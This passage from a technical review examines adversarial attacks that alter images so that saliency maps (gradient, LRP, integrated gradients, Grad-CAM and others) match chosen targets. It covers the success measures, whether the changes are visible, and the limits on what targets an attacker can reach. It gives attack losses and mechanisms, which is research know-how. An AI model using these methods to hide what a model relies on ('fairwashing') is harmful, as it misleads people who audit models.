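| Equal to the mean | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | −0.26 |
| Three times the mean | $7.1\times10^{-9}$ | $1.4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.86 |

An error of $10^{-9}$ is worse than no match in the first row but a close match in the second, so MSE alone cannot rank attribution methods by how well an attacker can manipulate them.

The MSE also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 1/49 as many pixels as a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, so the square of its mean score is about 2,400 times larger. An MSE of $10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-10 is therefore comparable to one of about $4\times10^{-10}$ on ImageNet.

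### Similarity before the attack

Two unrelated photographs may already have similar maps, for example because both have their subject in the middle. How similar they are varies from one attribution method to another, so a high score after the attack may owe little to the attack. Rieger and Hansen correct for this by subtracting the similarity that existed beforehand:

$$\text{gain}=m\big(h^t,h(x_{adv})\big)-m\big(h^t,h(x)\big)$$

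where $m$ is any of the measures. A gain of zero means that the attack brought the map no closer to the target.

Suppose the PCC between the map and the target rises from 0.10 before the attack to 0.80 after it under method A, and from 0.55 to 0.85 under method B. Method B has the higher final score, but its gain is 0.30, compared with 0.70 for method A. For MSE, a more negative gain means a more successful attack, so if the error falls from $2.0\times10^{-9}$ to $0.5\times10^{-9}$, the gain is $-1.5\times10^{-9}$.

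The correction doesn't account for how much each method could have gained. Method B started at 0.55 and could have gained at most 0.45, so its gain of 0.30 is two thirds of what was possible. Method A achieved 78% of its possible gain, so the two methods are much closer by this measure than by raw gain.

Subtraction also doesn't stop MSE from depending on how concentrated the maps are. In Rieger and Hansen's results, the attack lowered MSE by $0.92\times10^{-9}$ for gradient maps and by $3.25\times10^{-9}$ for guided backpropagation, although the two methods' PCC scores were close, at 0.74 and 0.77. The correction is described in the text as applying to every measure, but only the MSE column is marked as a difference in the appendix, so the PCC scores may be uncorrected. PCC reported both before and after the attack is easier to interpret than MSE, with or without subtraction.

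### Do the scores agree with what people see?

Several researchers who use these measures doubt them. Rieger and Hansen observed informally that MSE is a poor guide to how much a map appears to have changed, and they suspect that outliers are the reason. A single pixel can be enough to distort the MSE. If a pixel holds 1% of the target map's total score and the manipulated map scores it zero, that pixel alone adds about $2\times10^{-9}$ to the MSE. It would hardly show in a picture, because Rieger and Hansen clip their maps at the 99th percentile when drawing them, so the 500 or so brightest pixels get the same colour.

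In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) attacked maps without access to the network's gradients. They similarly observed that a smaller L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) does not necessarily make an attack more "convincing", and they list a better measure of success as an open problem.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance a map's centre of mass moves agreed better with their own impressions of how much the map had changed. Their attacks on the centre of mass and on the most important pixels had similar effects on rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap, but the centre-of-mass attack changed the map more noticeably. However, this distance can't show whether a map matches a target map, because a ring and a solid disc can have the same centre of mass.

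### Is the change to the image really invisible?

Since the attacker's loss does not limit the change to the image, the claim that nobody can see it needs separate evidence. Dombrowski and colleagues call the change "hardly perceptible" in their abstract and "imperceptible" in their conclusion. The main papers support such claims in different ways:

| Work | Limit on the change | Reported image difference | Other support |
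|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | At most 8 of 255 brightness levels per value in the main examples | The limit itself | Example pictures |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | None | SSIM, PCC and MSE, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | Authors' inspection; all images published |
| Rieger and Hansen | None | Average MSE from 0.0013 to 0.0110 | Authors' inspection; example pictures |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | None | Average error, rising during the attack | Example pictures |

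Rieger and Hansen do not give the range of their pixel values, so their image errors are difficult to judge. If the values run from 0 to 1, the square roots of these MSEs correspond to typical changes of about 9 to 27 brightness levels out of 255. If they run from −1 to 1, the default preprocessing in the appendix, the changes are about 5 to 13 levels. If they run from 0 to 255, the changes are a tenth of a level or less, and rounding would erase most of the change when the attacker saved the image as an ordinary file.

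Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also leave out the pixel scale. Their image error roughly triples during the attack while the map error falls, so the most altered image produces the best-matching map. They still describe the images as "virtually identical".

Researchers have tested whether people notice ordinary adversarial examples. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 bird photographs, one at a time. Some were unaltered, and in others an attack had changed pixel values by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. Viewers mostly missed the smallest changes. They identified most of the altered images at a limit of 4 levels and over 80% at 8 levels, the limit that Ghorbani and colleagues use in their main examples.

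This casts doubt on the claim that such changes are invisible but doesn't refute it. Redgrave and Czajka's images came from attacks on the label, which may leave a different pattern of noise. The viewers had also seen examples of altered images and knew to look for more. A doctor reading a scan would have no such warning and no original for comparison.

In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to an attack on explanations. They added an output layer that detects features shared by pairs of classes, such as dogs and cats, and an automatic check that the detected features fit the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, changing only the predicted class required an average L2 change of 0.31 to the image, while changing it and passing the check required 5.31. Online workers recognised the first kind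 of altered image 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and the second kind 85% of the time.

The attacker had to control the explanation as well as the label, which made the change visible. This result may not apply to saliency maps, because the explanation was a list of features and the attacker also had to change the predicted class. A targeted attack on a saliency map leaves the predicted class unchanged.

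No published study appears to have tested whether people notice the changes made to an image so that its saliency map matches a target, or whether they would mistake the resulting map for the target. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) notes that researchers have rarely evaluated saliency maps with people, and argues that user studies are necessary to find out whether a problem is noticeable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for trust and sufficiency, but the maps came from differently trained networks and unmanipulated test images.

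## Which attribution methods can be steered, and how closely?

An attacker can steer all six of the methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tested in 2019. For each method, they manipulated 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs, using a pretrained VGG-16 network. In each run, they paired two photographs at random and altered one until its map resembled the other's, which served as the target. Random pairing prevented them from favouring photographs whose maps already looked alike.

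None of the manipulated images changed class. To detect smaller effects on the output, the researchers measured the distance between the class probabilities before and after manipulation, $\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|$. The median distance was on the order of $10^{-3}$ for every method. Moving about 0.07 percentage points of probability from one class to another gives a distance of 0.001, far too little to explain why a photograph of a dog would get the map of a cat.

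Dombrowski and colleagues show box plots of the SSIM, PCC and MSE between the manipulated maps and their targets, and conclude that the two closely resemble each other for all six methods. They also uploaded the results of every run so that readers could judge for themselves. The comparison ignores signs, so a pixel marked as raising the class score in the target map may be marked as lowering it in the manipulated one.

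### Other networks and images

Dombrowski and colleagues list six methods, four network architectures and two datasets among their paper's contributions, and their experiments cover ten of the 48 possible combinations. On ImageNet, they attacked all six methods on VGG-16 but only the gradient map on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-10, they attacked only LRP, on a VGG-16 they had trained to about 92% accuracy, and they show two example images.

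The similarity scores for the gradient map were comparable on all four networks, even though the networks differ considerably in design. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, while ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 have connections that skip layers. The weakness of gradient maps is therefore not specific to VGG-16.

This paper's evidence for the other five methods comes only from VGG-16. This matters most for LRP and PatternAttribution, because a different architecture can mean a different formula to attack. LRP needs a propagation rule for each type of layer, and PatternAttribution needs patterns learned for each network, whereas the gradient formula applies unchanged to any differentiable network.

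### Scores for four methods

Rieger and Hansen report numerical average scores for attacks on four of the six methods. They used 100 images, again on VGG-16, with the learning rates and β schedule from Dombrowski and colleagues. Rieger and Hansen had already published the same scores in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), so the two papers count as one experiment.

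| Attacked method | Correlation with the target (PCC) | Top-10% overlap | Image MSE | Typical pixel change, relative to the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2.0 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 1.9 |

The last column is the square root of each image MSE divided by the square root of the gradient's image MSE. The correlations and overlaps may already exclude the similarity that existed before the attack, but the more cautious reading is that they show the final similarity without this correction.

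On that reading, the match is good but far from exact. The target map accounts for 55% of the variation in the manipulated map at a correlation of 0.74, and 67% at 0.82. At an overlap of 0.40 to 0.49, the two maps share between 2,000 and 2,500 of their roughly 5,000 brightest pixels, compared with about 500 for unrelated maps. More than half of the brightest pixels are in the wrong place, although many may be only slightly off.

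Gradient maps have the simplest formula but the lowest correlation with their targets, possibly because they are noisy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that fine-grained artefacts often dominate pixel-level maps, and Rieger and Hansen say that guided backpropagation removes visual noise in the gradient map. To get a high correlation with a target gradient map, the attacker would have to reproduce its noise pixel by pixel.

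### Why the scores do not give a ranking

The attacks changed the images by different amounts, so the correlations alone don't show which method is easiest to steer. Integrated gradients had the highest correlation and the gradient the lowest, but the typical pixel change was also almost twice as large for integrated gradients. The gradient map might have matched its target just as well if the attack had changed the image as much.

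Some pairs of methods can still be compared. The attack on LRP matched its targets more closely than the attack on guided backpropagation, with less than half the image MSE, so LRP was easier to steer in this experiment. It also matched its targets about as closely as the attack on integrated gradients, with less than half the image MSE. The attack on the gradient had the poorest match but the smallest image change, so the gradient cannot be clearly ranked against the other methods.

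Even these comparisons depend on the attack settings. Dombrowski and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for integrated gradients, 25 times the 0.0002 they used for LRP, and a high learning rate can change pixels more than necessary. A fair ranking would limit the image change equally for every method and tune each attack to do its best within that limit.

Rieger and Hansen also ran an easier attack, which tries to empty a square in the middle of the map and does not constrain the rest. The square covers a quarter of the image, in the area where a photograph's subject usually appears. It held between 34% and 41% of the total score before the attack, and afterwards 2.1% for the gradient, 1.5% for integrated gradients, 0.8% for guided backpropagation and 0.4% for LRP. The attack worked best on LRP and least well on the gradient, but here too it had no common limit on the image change.

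### What the attack has to move

In a gradient map, the attacker has to move a single gradient by switching the right combination of ReLUs.

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the attacker also has to account for the value of each pixel. To give pixel $i$, with value $x_i$, the score $h^t_i$, the attacker has to make its gradient equal $h^t_i/x_i$. A pixel with a value of 0.1 needs ten times the gradient of a pixel with a value of 1 for the same score, and a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever its gradient.

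Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the backward pass, so a value passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active and the value is positive. An attacker who switches a ReLU on or off in a late layer can therefore change the sign of the value that reaches an active ReLU in an earlier layer, and so change whether that value passes.

A known weakness of guided backpropagation is that its maps depend little on the network's weights, which might have been expected to make them hard to steer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the method fails a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replace a network's weights with random values and check whether the map changes. The maps must therefore depend largely on the image itself, which may be why the attack on guided backpropagation changed the image the most. The learning rate does not explain this, because the attack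 on the gradient used the same rate, 0.001, and changed the image far less, while the attack on integrated gradients used a higher rate.

An attacker who can change only the image can manipulate PatternAttribution without altering the patterns it uses, which are learned from real data. The attacker can use the same switches as for the gradient, but with different weights attached to them. Rieger and Hansen did not attack PatternAttribution, so the evidence that it can be manipulated comes from the 2019 experiment.

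### Why averaging along a path did not protect integrated gradients

In Rieger and Hansen's test, integrated-gradients maps matched their targets as closely as any other maps did, even though averaging should make them steadier. Each score in an integrated-gradients map is the average of 30 gradients, so a jump in one gradient would hardly change it.

This is because the 30 gradients do not change independently. They are taken at points $\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})$ on the line from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the image $x$. If the attacker changes the image by $\delta$, each point moves by $t\delta$. All the points therefore move in the same direction, but those near the baseline hardly move, while those near the image move by almost $\delta$.

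The two-pixel network $g(x)=x_2+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$, which returns the value of the brighter pixel, is an extreme case. With a black baseline, the path to the image $(1.01, 1.00)$ consists of darker copies of that image. Pixel 1 is brighter in every copy, so every gradient on the path is $(1,0)$ and the integrated-gradients map is $(1.01, 0)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 gives the manipulated image $(1.00, 1.01)$, for which every gradient is $(0,1)$ and the map is $(0, 1.01)$.

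Both maps satisfy completeness, since the scores in each add up to the output of 1.01. Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so an attacker who keeps the output constant can still move the scores to other pixels.

The gradients agree along the whole path in any ReLU network whose neurons have no constant terms, because darkening the image scales every neuron's input by the same factor and switches nothing. VGG-16 does have constant terms, so its gradients vary along the path. There the attacker needs a change to the image whose effects at different points add up instead of cancelling:

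$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}=\delta_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,dt+(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 t\,H_{ij}\,dt$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and the formula uses the gradient and the second derivatives $H$ at each point of the path. On a ReLU network, the attacker uses the softplus copy to get a non-zero $H$. The second integral averages the curvature along the path, with more weight on the points near the image. Only this average has to turn the map toward the target, so the individual gradients can take any values that produce it.

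Averaging gradients increases the computation an attack needs more than it limits how closely the map can be steered. The attack on integrated gradients takes 500 steps with 30 gradients per map, so it computes 15,000 gradients. This is ten times as many as the attack on the plain gradient map, which takes 1,500 steps with one gradient per step.

In the two-pixel network, averaging over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, greatly reduces the change in the map. If the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, pixel 1 is brighter in about 53% of the noisy copies of the original image and about 47% of the noisy copies of the manipulated one. The averaged map moves only from $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.47, 0.53)$, because the noise puts copies on both sides of the kink, whereas the path to the image stays on one side.

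For the two-pixel network, the integrated gradients map jumps from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$ as the image crosses the line where the two pixels are equal. The network is therefore also a counterexample to a table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which lists integrated gradients as continuous in the input.

### Relevance that depends on activations

Switching ReLUs that are close to zero changes an LRP explanation very little. In the earlier example of the $z^+$ rule, three neurons made positive contributions of 1, 1 and 0 to the neuron above them. Suppose a fourth neuron, with a weight of 1, has just switched on with an activation of 0.01. Its share of the relevance is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%. The gradient, by contrast, immediately passes through this neuron at full strength, just as it does through the neuron with an activation of 1 and the same weight.

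To manipulate an LRP map, an attacker therefore has to change the activations themselves by a noticeable amount, in many neurons, without changing the output. The experiments show that small pixel changes can do this. Each layer combines many slightly altered values, so the changes can grow from layer to layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists LRP among the methods that are continuous in the input. Continuity rules out jumps in the map, but not very steep changes.

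To study how such an attack works inside VGG-16, Chormai and colleagues attacked the network's LRP maps for images of Tibetan terriers. On average, the manipulated maps were closer to their targets than to the original maps. They then split each manipulated map at the tenth convolutional layer into the relevance that flows through the single direction in the layer's activations that matters most for recognising the breed, and the remaining relevance. They had found this direction from 500 training images.

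The part from the main direction remained closer to the original map than to the target. In the rest, the positive scores resembled the target, while the negative scores resembled a piece of the original map with its sign reversed. The attack therefore left much of the original explanation in place and added relevance in the rest that partly cancelled it. This result covers one breed and one layer. When the researchers included more directions in the first part, that part also began to resemble the target.

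### Does an image computed for one method fool another?

An attacker may not know which attribution method a reviewer will use. Rieger and Hansen tested whether an attack computed against one method also works on another. They took 100 images manipulated against guided backpropagation, computed an LRP map for each, and compared how closely the two maps matched their targets. For most images, both the correlation and the top-10% overlap were lower for LRP, and they conclude that the attack performs much worse on LRP than on guided backpropagation. They show the results as scatter plots without averages, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The appendix has similar plots for attacks computed against the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP.

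*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 for four very different methods, and attributed it to the different kinds of information they use. Guided backpropagation and LRP are more closely related, since both work backward through the network, but attacks still transferred poorly between them. Rieger and Hansen suggest that attacks exploit places where the gradient happens to vary sharply. A more specific explanation, based on the two methods' formulas, is that an image made to manipulate guided backpropagation can rely on ReLUs that are only just on or off, and LRP gives such neurons almost no relevance.

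Changes to the weights carry over between attribution methods better than changes to the image. Rieger and Hansen point out that Heo and colleagues' model tampering affected all the attribution methods they considered. Altered weights enter every method's formula, whereas a manipulated image exploits the details of one.

Poor transfer gives a reviewer only limited protection. Even when LRP's score is low, the attack may have scrambled the LRP map. A reviewer who computes both maps would then see them disagree, but attribution methods often disagree without any attack. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

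An attacker who knows that a reviewer will compute several maps could also add a term to the loss for each method's map. Rieger and Hansen tested a related attack on the average of three methods' maps, and the match with the target was less close than for any single method.

### Grad-CAM

All six methods in the 2019 experiment work backward from the class score to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, and neither Dombrowski and colleagues nor Rieger and Hansen attacked it. Rieger and Hansen say they left it out because they concentrated on methods that others had already shown to be vulnerable, so its absence from their table is not evidence that it resists attack.

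The structure of many networks gives reason to think that it does not. Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and the two give the same map, apart from a constant factor and Grad-CAM's removal of negative values, on networks that average each feature map of the last convolutional layer and then apply one linear layer. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are built this way. If $a_k[i,j]$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight from that feature map to class $c$, then the map and the class score are

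$$m_c[i,j]=\sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k[i,j],\qquad z_c=\sum_{i,j} m_c[i,j]$$

The class score is a weighted sum of the feature map totals (leaving out a constant term and the division by the number of positions). If an attacker could move activation from the top left of a feature map to the bottom right, the CAM map would change and the output would stay exactly the same. The map is also small, with 7 by 7 values on ResNet-18, so the attacker has 49 numbers to match instead of 50,176. And since the map contains activations instead of their derivatives, the attacker can use gradient descent to change it even on a ReLU network. The formulas do not determine whether invisible changes to the pixels can move enough activation from one position to another.

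The closest experiments involve a different task. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* attacks CAM with a loss that contains a target map, and its appendix extends the attack to Grad-CAM, but the main attack also changes the predicted class. In the paper's opening example, the target is the image's original map, so the wrong label comes with a normal-looking explanation. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) also attacks CAM, Grad-CAM and a third method while trying to keep each map close to the original.

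Changing the label while keeping the map the same requires control over the map, because the map for the new class would otherwise tend to look different. It demands less than the 2019 experiment did, because the network already produces the desired map for an almost identical image, whereas a dog photograph has no such connection with the map of a cat.

### Methods that cover parts of the image

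Some methods find out what matters by covering or replacing parts of the image and observing how the output changes. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* attacks one of them, called MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement by noise sharply lowers the class score. The map is then the result of a search, and the attacker cannot simply differentiate it. The attack becomes a search that contains another search:

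$$\min_{x}\ \ell_{adv}\big(x,m_*(x)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad m_*(x)=\arg\min_m\ \ell_{map}(m;x)$$

The inner search finds the map for the current image, and the outer search changes the image to bring that map closer to the target. Running the inner search from scratch at every step would take too long, so the attack alternates between small changes to the map and small changes to the image.

The same paper attacks a method called RTS, which trains a second network to produce the map in one pass. Ordinary gradient descent often failed against RTS. The attack worked better with an extra loss term that pushes the second network's internal representation of the image toward the attacker's chosen class. As with CAM, both versions of the attack change the predicted class.

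Plain occlusion covers one patch at a time and scores it by how far the output falls:

$$h_i(x)=g(x)-g(x^{(i)})$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the image with patch $i$ covered. The attacker has to hold $g(x)$ constant while lowering the output for some covered copies and raising it for others. This needs only first derivatives, so the kinks of the ReLU are no obstacle. If the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 has 196 covered copies, and each step of the attack needs a pass through the network for every copy. The copies also differ from one another in only two patches, which makes it hard to push their outputs apart. Ordinary adversarial examples show that a tiny change can move one output a long way, but moving 196 related outputs in different directions at once is a harder problem. The white-box experiments on the six methods do not address it.

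LIME and KernelSHAP also rely on altered copies of the input. They vary which features are present, then fit a simple model to the outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how Slack and colleagues attacked both methods by training a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial copies these methods generate. This attack changes the model, so it leaves open whether someone who can change only the image could produce a chosen SHAP map.

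### A general claim that goes beyond its sources

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents manipulability as a general property of gradient-based explanations of ReLU networks, and names the gradient map, gradient × input and Grad-CAM. It cites Dombrowski and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues for the constructions. Both cited papers include the gradient map, and gradient × input is one of the six methods in the 2019 experiment, but neither paper targets Grad-CAM.

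Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs, with a small network called SqueezeNet, and on CIFAR-10, with a network of their own. They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, which is closely related to LRP, on 100 photographs. They showed that an attacker can disturb a DeepLIFT map or draw it toward a region. None of their attacks targeted a whole map, so their results don't show how closely a DeepLIFT map could match a chosen one.

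The survey's explanation does not fit Grad-CAM either. It attributes the attacks to maps that are constant within each linear region of the network and jump at the borders. On a network that averages its feature maps before one linear layer, the Grad-CAM map consists of activations, which change continuously with the image, and the survey's table lists Grad-CAM as continuous. Grad-CAM may well be steerable, for the reasons given above, but the two cited papers do not establish this, and the mechanism would have to be different.

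### How old the tested networks are

The survey appeared in 2026, after literature searches between January and April 2025, but its general result about manipulated inputs is based on papers from 2017 and 2019. The 2019 experiment used networks that date from 2012 to 2016. Rieger and Hansen used VGG-16 again in 2020, as did Chormai and colleagues in 2022.

Chormai and colleagues ran the manipulation experiment only on VGG-16, although they had also implemented LRP for a newer network, NFNet-F0, and used it elsewhere in the same paper to study how a network distinguishes butterfly species. NFNet-F0 classifies 82% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72% for their VGG-16. The high scores for LRP, the easiest method to manipulate in Rieger and Hansen's comparison, therefore all come from a single network design from 2014.

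## Which maps can the attacker ask for?

The target $h^t$ in the map term of the attacker's loss, $\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2$, can be any list of scores. Most experiments use the map of another photograph, but an attacker could also draw a target by hand or specify only part of it. However, each attribution method can produce only certain maps. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that they can change an explanation to "an arbitrary target map", and so do Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, who write "any target map". Researchers have also tested few targets that look unlike the maps a network normally produces.

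### The targets that researchers have tried

The table gives the term that the attacker lowers for each kind of target. $x'$ is another image, $T$ is a map that the attacker draws, $A$ is a region whose score should rise, and $B$ is a region whose score should fall. The attacker combines each term with a condition on the network's output.

| Target | Term to lower | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Another image's map | $\lVert h(x_{adv})-h(x')\rVert^2$ | Dombrowski and colleagues, Rieger and Hansen, Chormai and colleagues |
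| Written text | $\lVert h(x_{adv})-T\rVert^2$ | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| A random rectangle or circle | $\lVert h(x_{adv})-T\rVert^2$ | *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* |
| Score gathered in a region | $-\sum_{i\in A}h_i(x_{adv})$ | Ghorbani and colleagues |
| A region emptied of score | $\sum_{i\in B}h_i(x_{adv})$ | Rieger and Hansen |

In the opening figure of the 2019 paper, the map of a manipulated image reads "this explanation was manipulated". The caption describes the target as an image with a text. The target map was probably the text itself, but it could also have been the network's map for a picture of the text, which would make it another real map.

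To concentrate saliency in a chosen region, Ghorbani and colleagues first divide each map by the sum of its scores. Otherwise the attacker could raise the region's total by scaling up the whole map without changing its pattern. In the trailer truck example, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour outlined the cloud, so the attacker could target an object rather than a box.

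The evidence for this attack consists of example pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues say they could not compute average results because every image needs its own target area. But they could have chosen an area in each image and averaged the share of the score inside it before and after the attack. Rieger and Hansen report this kind of average for the opposite aim, removing the score from a region.

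Region targets are still in use. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) introduces X-Shift, an attack on models that process both images and text. It moves their heatmaps toward chosen regions while keeping the prediction the same, and favours changes to few pixels.

### Emptying the centre of the map

Rieger and Hansen do not give the loss for their attack on the central square, but the sum in the last row of the table above fits their description. They credit the idea to Ghorbani and colleagues, whose most similar attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were most important in the original map. In Rieger and Hansen's attack, the attacker chooses the area instead.

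| Attribution method | Share in the square before the attack | Share after | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 34% | 2.1% | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 41% | 0.8% | 2% |
| LRP | 37% | 0.4% | 1% |

The square covers a quarter of the image, so a completely even map would put 25% of its score there. After the attack, the average pixel in the square had about 8% of the map's mean score for the gradient and under 2% for LRP. The rest of the map gained what the square lost, and its scores rose by between 48% and 68%. (An average of three methods' maps kept 14% of the square's original share.)

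These are shares of a total, so they do not show whether the scores in the square fell or the scores around it rose. For LRP with the $z^+$ rule the total is fixed, so the scores in the square must have fallen. A gradient map has no fixed total, so in principle the attack could have left the gradients in the square unchanged and made those outside about 25 times larger. The square would look dark either way, because drawing software usually scales the colours to the brightest pixels.

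Emptying a region of the map should be much easier than matching a whole map, because the attacker has to control only one sum, while a target map for a 224 by 224 image specifies 50,176 scores.

The easier attack may be enough for many purposes. Rieger and Hansen worry about "fairwashing", in which someone hides the features a model really uses and presents harmless ones instead. Hiding a feature requires only an empty region. But a map that is blank over the dog in a dog photograph could make a viewer suspicious, so the attacker would also want the remaining score to fall somewhere plausible.

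### What the attribution method rules out

A ReLU network has a finite number of gradient maps, one for each of its linear regions. The two-pixel network has only two, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the attacker's target is $(0.5,0.5)$, both maps give a map term of 0.5, so the attacker cannot get it any lower. VGG-16 has far more regions, so the gaps between its available maps may be much smaller.

The maps that an attacker can ask for depend on the image as well as the network, because a map on that list may require too large a change to the image. Changing each pixel of the image $(1.01,1.00)$ by 0.01 is enough to get the map $(0,1)$ with the same output. To do the same with the image $(0.9,0.1)$, the attacker would have to raise pixel 2 to 0.9, which anyone would notice.

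Even with a smooth network, which removes the gaps, the attacker cannot match every map exactly. An image for VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, and a gradient map has one score for each. Keeping all 1,000 logits constant removes 1,000 degrees of freedom, which leaves 149,528 to control 150,528 scores. This rules out an exact match for most conceivable maps, although the attacker might still come very close.

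#### Colour channels

The attacker has much more freedom when researchers merge the three colour channels by adding up their absolute values, as Dombrowski and colleagues do. The target then contains 50,176 numbers instead of 150,528, so the attacker can adjust three input values for each number. If a pixel's target score is 0.6, its three channels can have scores of 0.6, 0 and 0, or 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, or any other combination whose absolute values add up to 0.6, because all of these produce the same map.

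This freedom disappears where the target is zero, because the absolute values add up to zero only if all three scores are zero. Large blank areas should therefore be among the hardest targets to produce for a noisy method such as the gradient. This may be one reason the gradient map kept more score in the empty square than any other method's map.

Merging the channels this way also prevents the attacker from asking for a map that shows some pixels counting against the predicted class.

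#### Fixed totals

For integrated gradients, completeness fixes the sum of the scores if the attacker keeps the output constant, so the attacker cannot produce a target map with a different sum. This excludes maps whose scores sum to zero, unless the image and the baseline have the same output. The constraint rules out few patterns, though, because any pattern with a nonzero sum can be scaled to have the required sum.

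The factor $(x-\bar{x})$ in the formula for integrated gradients limits the attacker more strictly. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero, as it does for gradient × input. An attacker who wanted the map to show bright letters across a night sky would have to lighten the sky slightly and then produce extremely large gradients there.

With the $z^+$ rule, the scores in every LRP map add up to 1, and none can be negative. The special rule at the pixels also gives no negative scores, because it measures each pixel value from the lower limit for positive weights and from the upper limit for negative ones. An attacker can therefore ask for a map that moves relevance from one place to another, but not for one that marks a pixel as evidence against the class.

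Chormai and colleagues rescaled each target because, in the LRP variant they attacked, the map's total depends on the class score. Suppose a two-pixel map has a total of 20 and the target is $(6,4)$, with a total of 10. Without rescaling, if the output term keeps the total at 20, the map with the smallest squared error from the target is $(11,9)$, which adds 5 to each pixel. The first pixel's share falls from 60% to 55%, so the pattern becomes fainter. Rescaling the target to $(12,8)$ gives it the right total and keeps the 60% share.

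#### Resolution

A CAM map on ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 values, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. An attacker can move a bright patch around such a map, but 49 values are too few to show a readable sentence or a sharp diagonal edge.

### Have researchers tested unnatural targets?

An advantage of using another photograph's map as the target is that at least one image has exactly this map, provided the same network and method produced it. The map already has the method's usual noise, it has no negative scores if the method allows none, and the attacker needs to change at most the total of its scores. Success with such targets shows that an attacker can exchange one real map for another, but not that a hand-drawn map would work as well.

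Apart from the written text, *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* has the best test of unnatural targets. For each image, the researchers drew a rectangle or circle at a random angle and position, and set the target map to 1 inside this patch and 0 outside. Using ResNet-50, they then measured how much the manipulated map differed from the original map and from the target patch, as an average absolute difference per pixel.

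| Attribution method | Distance from the original map | Distance from the target patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

For CAM, MASK and RTS, the manipulated map was far closer to the patch than to the original map. CAM came closest despite its low resolution, because the patch is a single filled shape and needs little detail.

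The gradient result is much weaker. An all-black map would have a distance of 0.10 from any patch that covers a tenth of the image, so a distance of 0.10 need not mean that the patch is visible. The sample maps in the same paper do resemble their patches, but the measured distance adds little evidence beyond them. A patch of even brightness is also hard to produce in a gradient map, where scores usually vary sharply between neighboring pixels.

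In this test, the attack also changed the predicted class to a randomly chosen one. It succeeded on at least 99% of images for all four methods. The new class cannot explain why the map shows a rectangle, so the attack does control the map. But the test doesn't show how well an attacker could draw the same rectangle while keeping the network's output constant.

A second test targeted a random wrong class and the map of an image from a third class, so that a photograph of one object got the label of a second and the explanation of a third. The attack changed the label as intended on every image. The researchers conclude from these two tests that an attacker can target "arbitrary predictions and interpretations". The tests support this for real maps and simple filled shapes. For the gradient and the other methods in the 2019 experiments, the only unnatural whole-map target is written text,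 and the evidence for it is a picture without a similarity score.

### Changing the label and keeping the map

Some attackers want the reverse: a wrong label with an explanation that looks normal. They might try this where a person checks the map for signs of an ordinary adversarial example. The loss in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, with the original map as the target, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{adv})=-\log p_t(x_{adv})+\lambda\,\|h(x_{adv})-h(x)\|^2$$

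where $p_t$ is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker has chosen and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map term. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. The researchers found it more efficient to run an ordinary attack on the label first, for example for 400 steps, and only then to add the map term.

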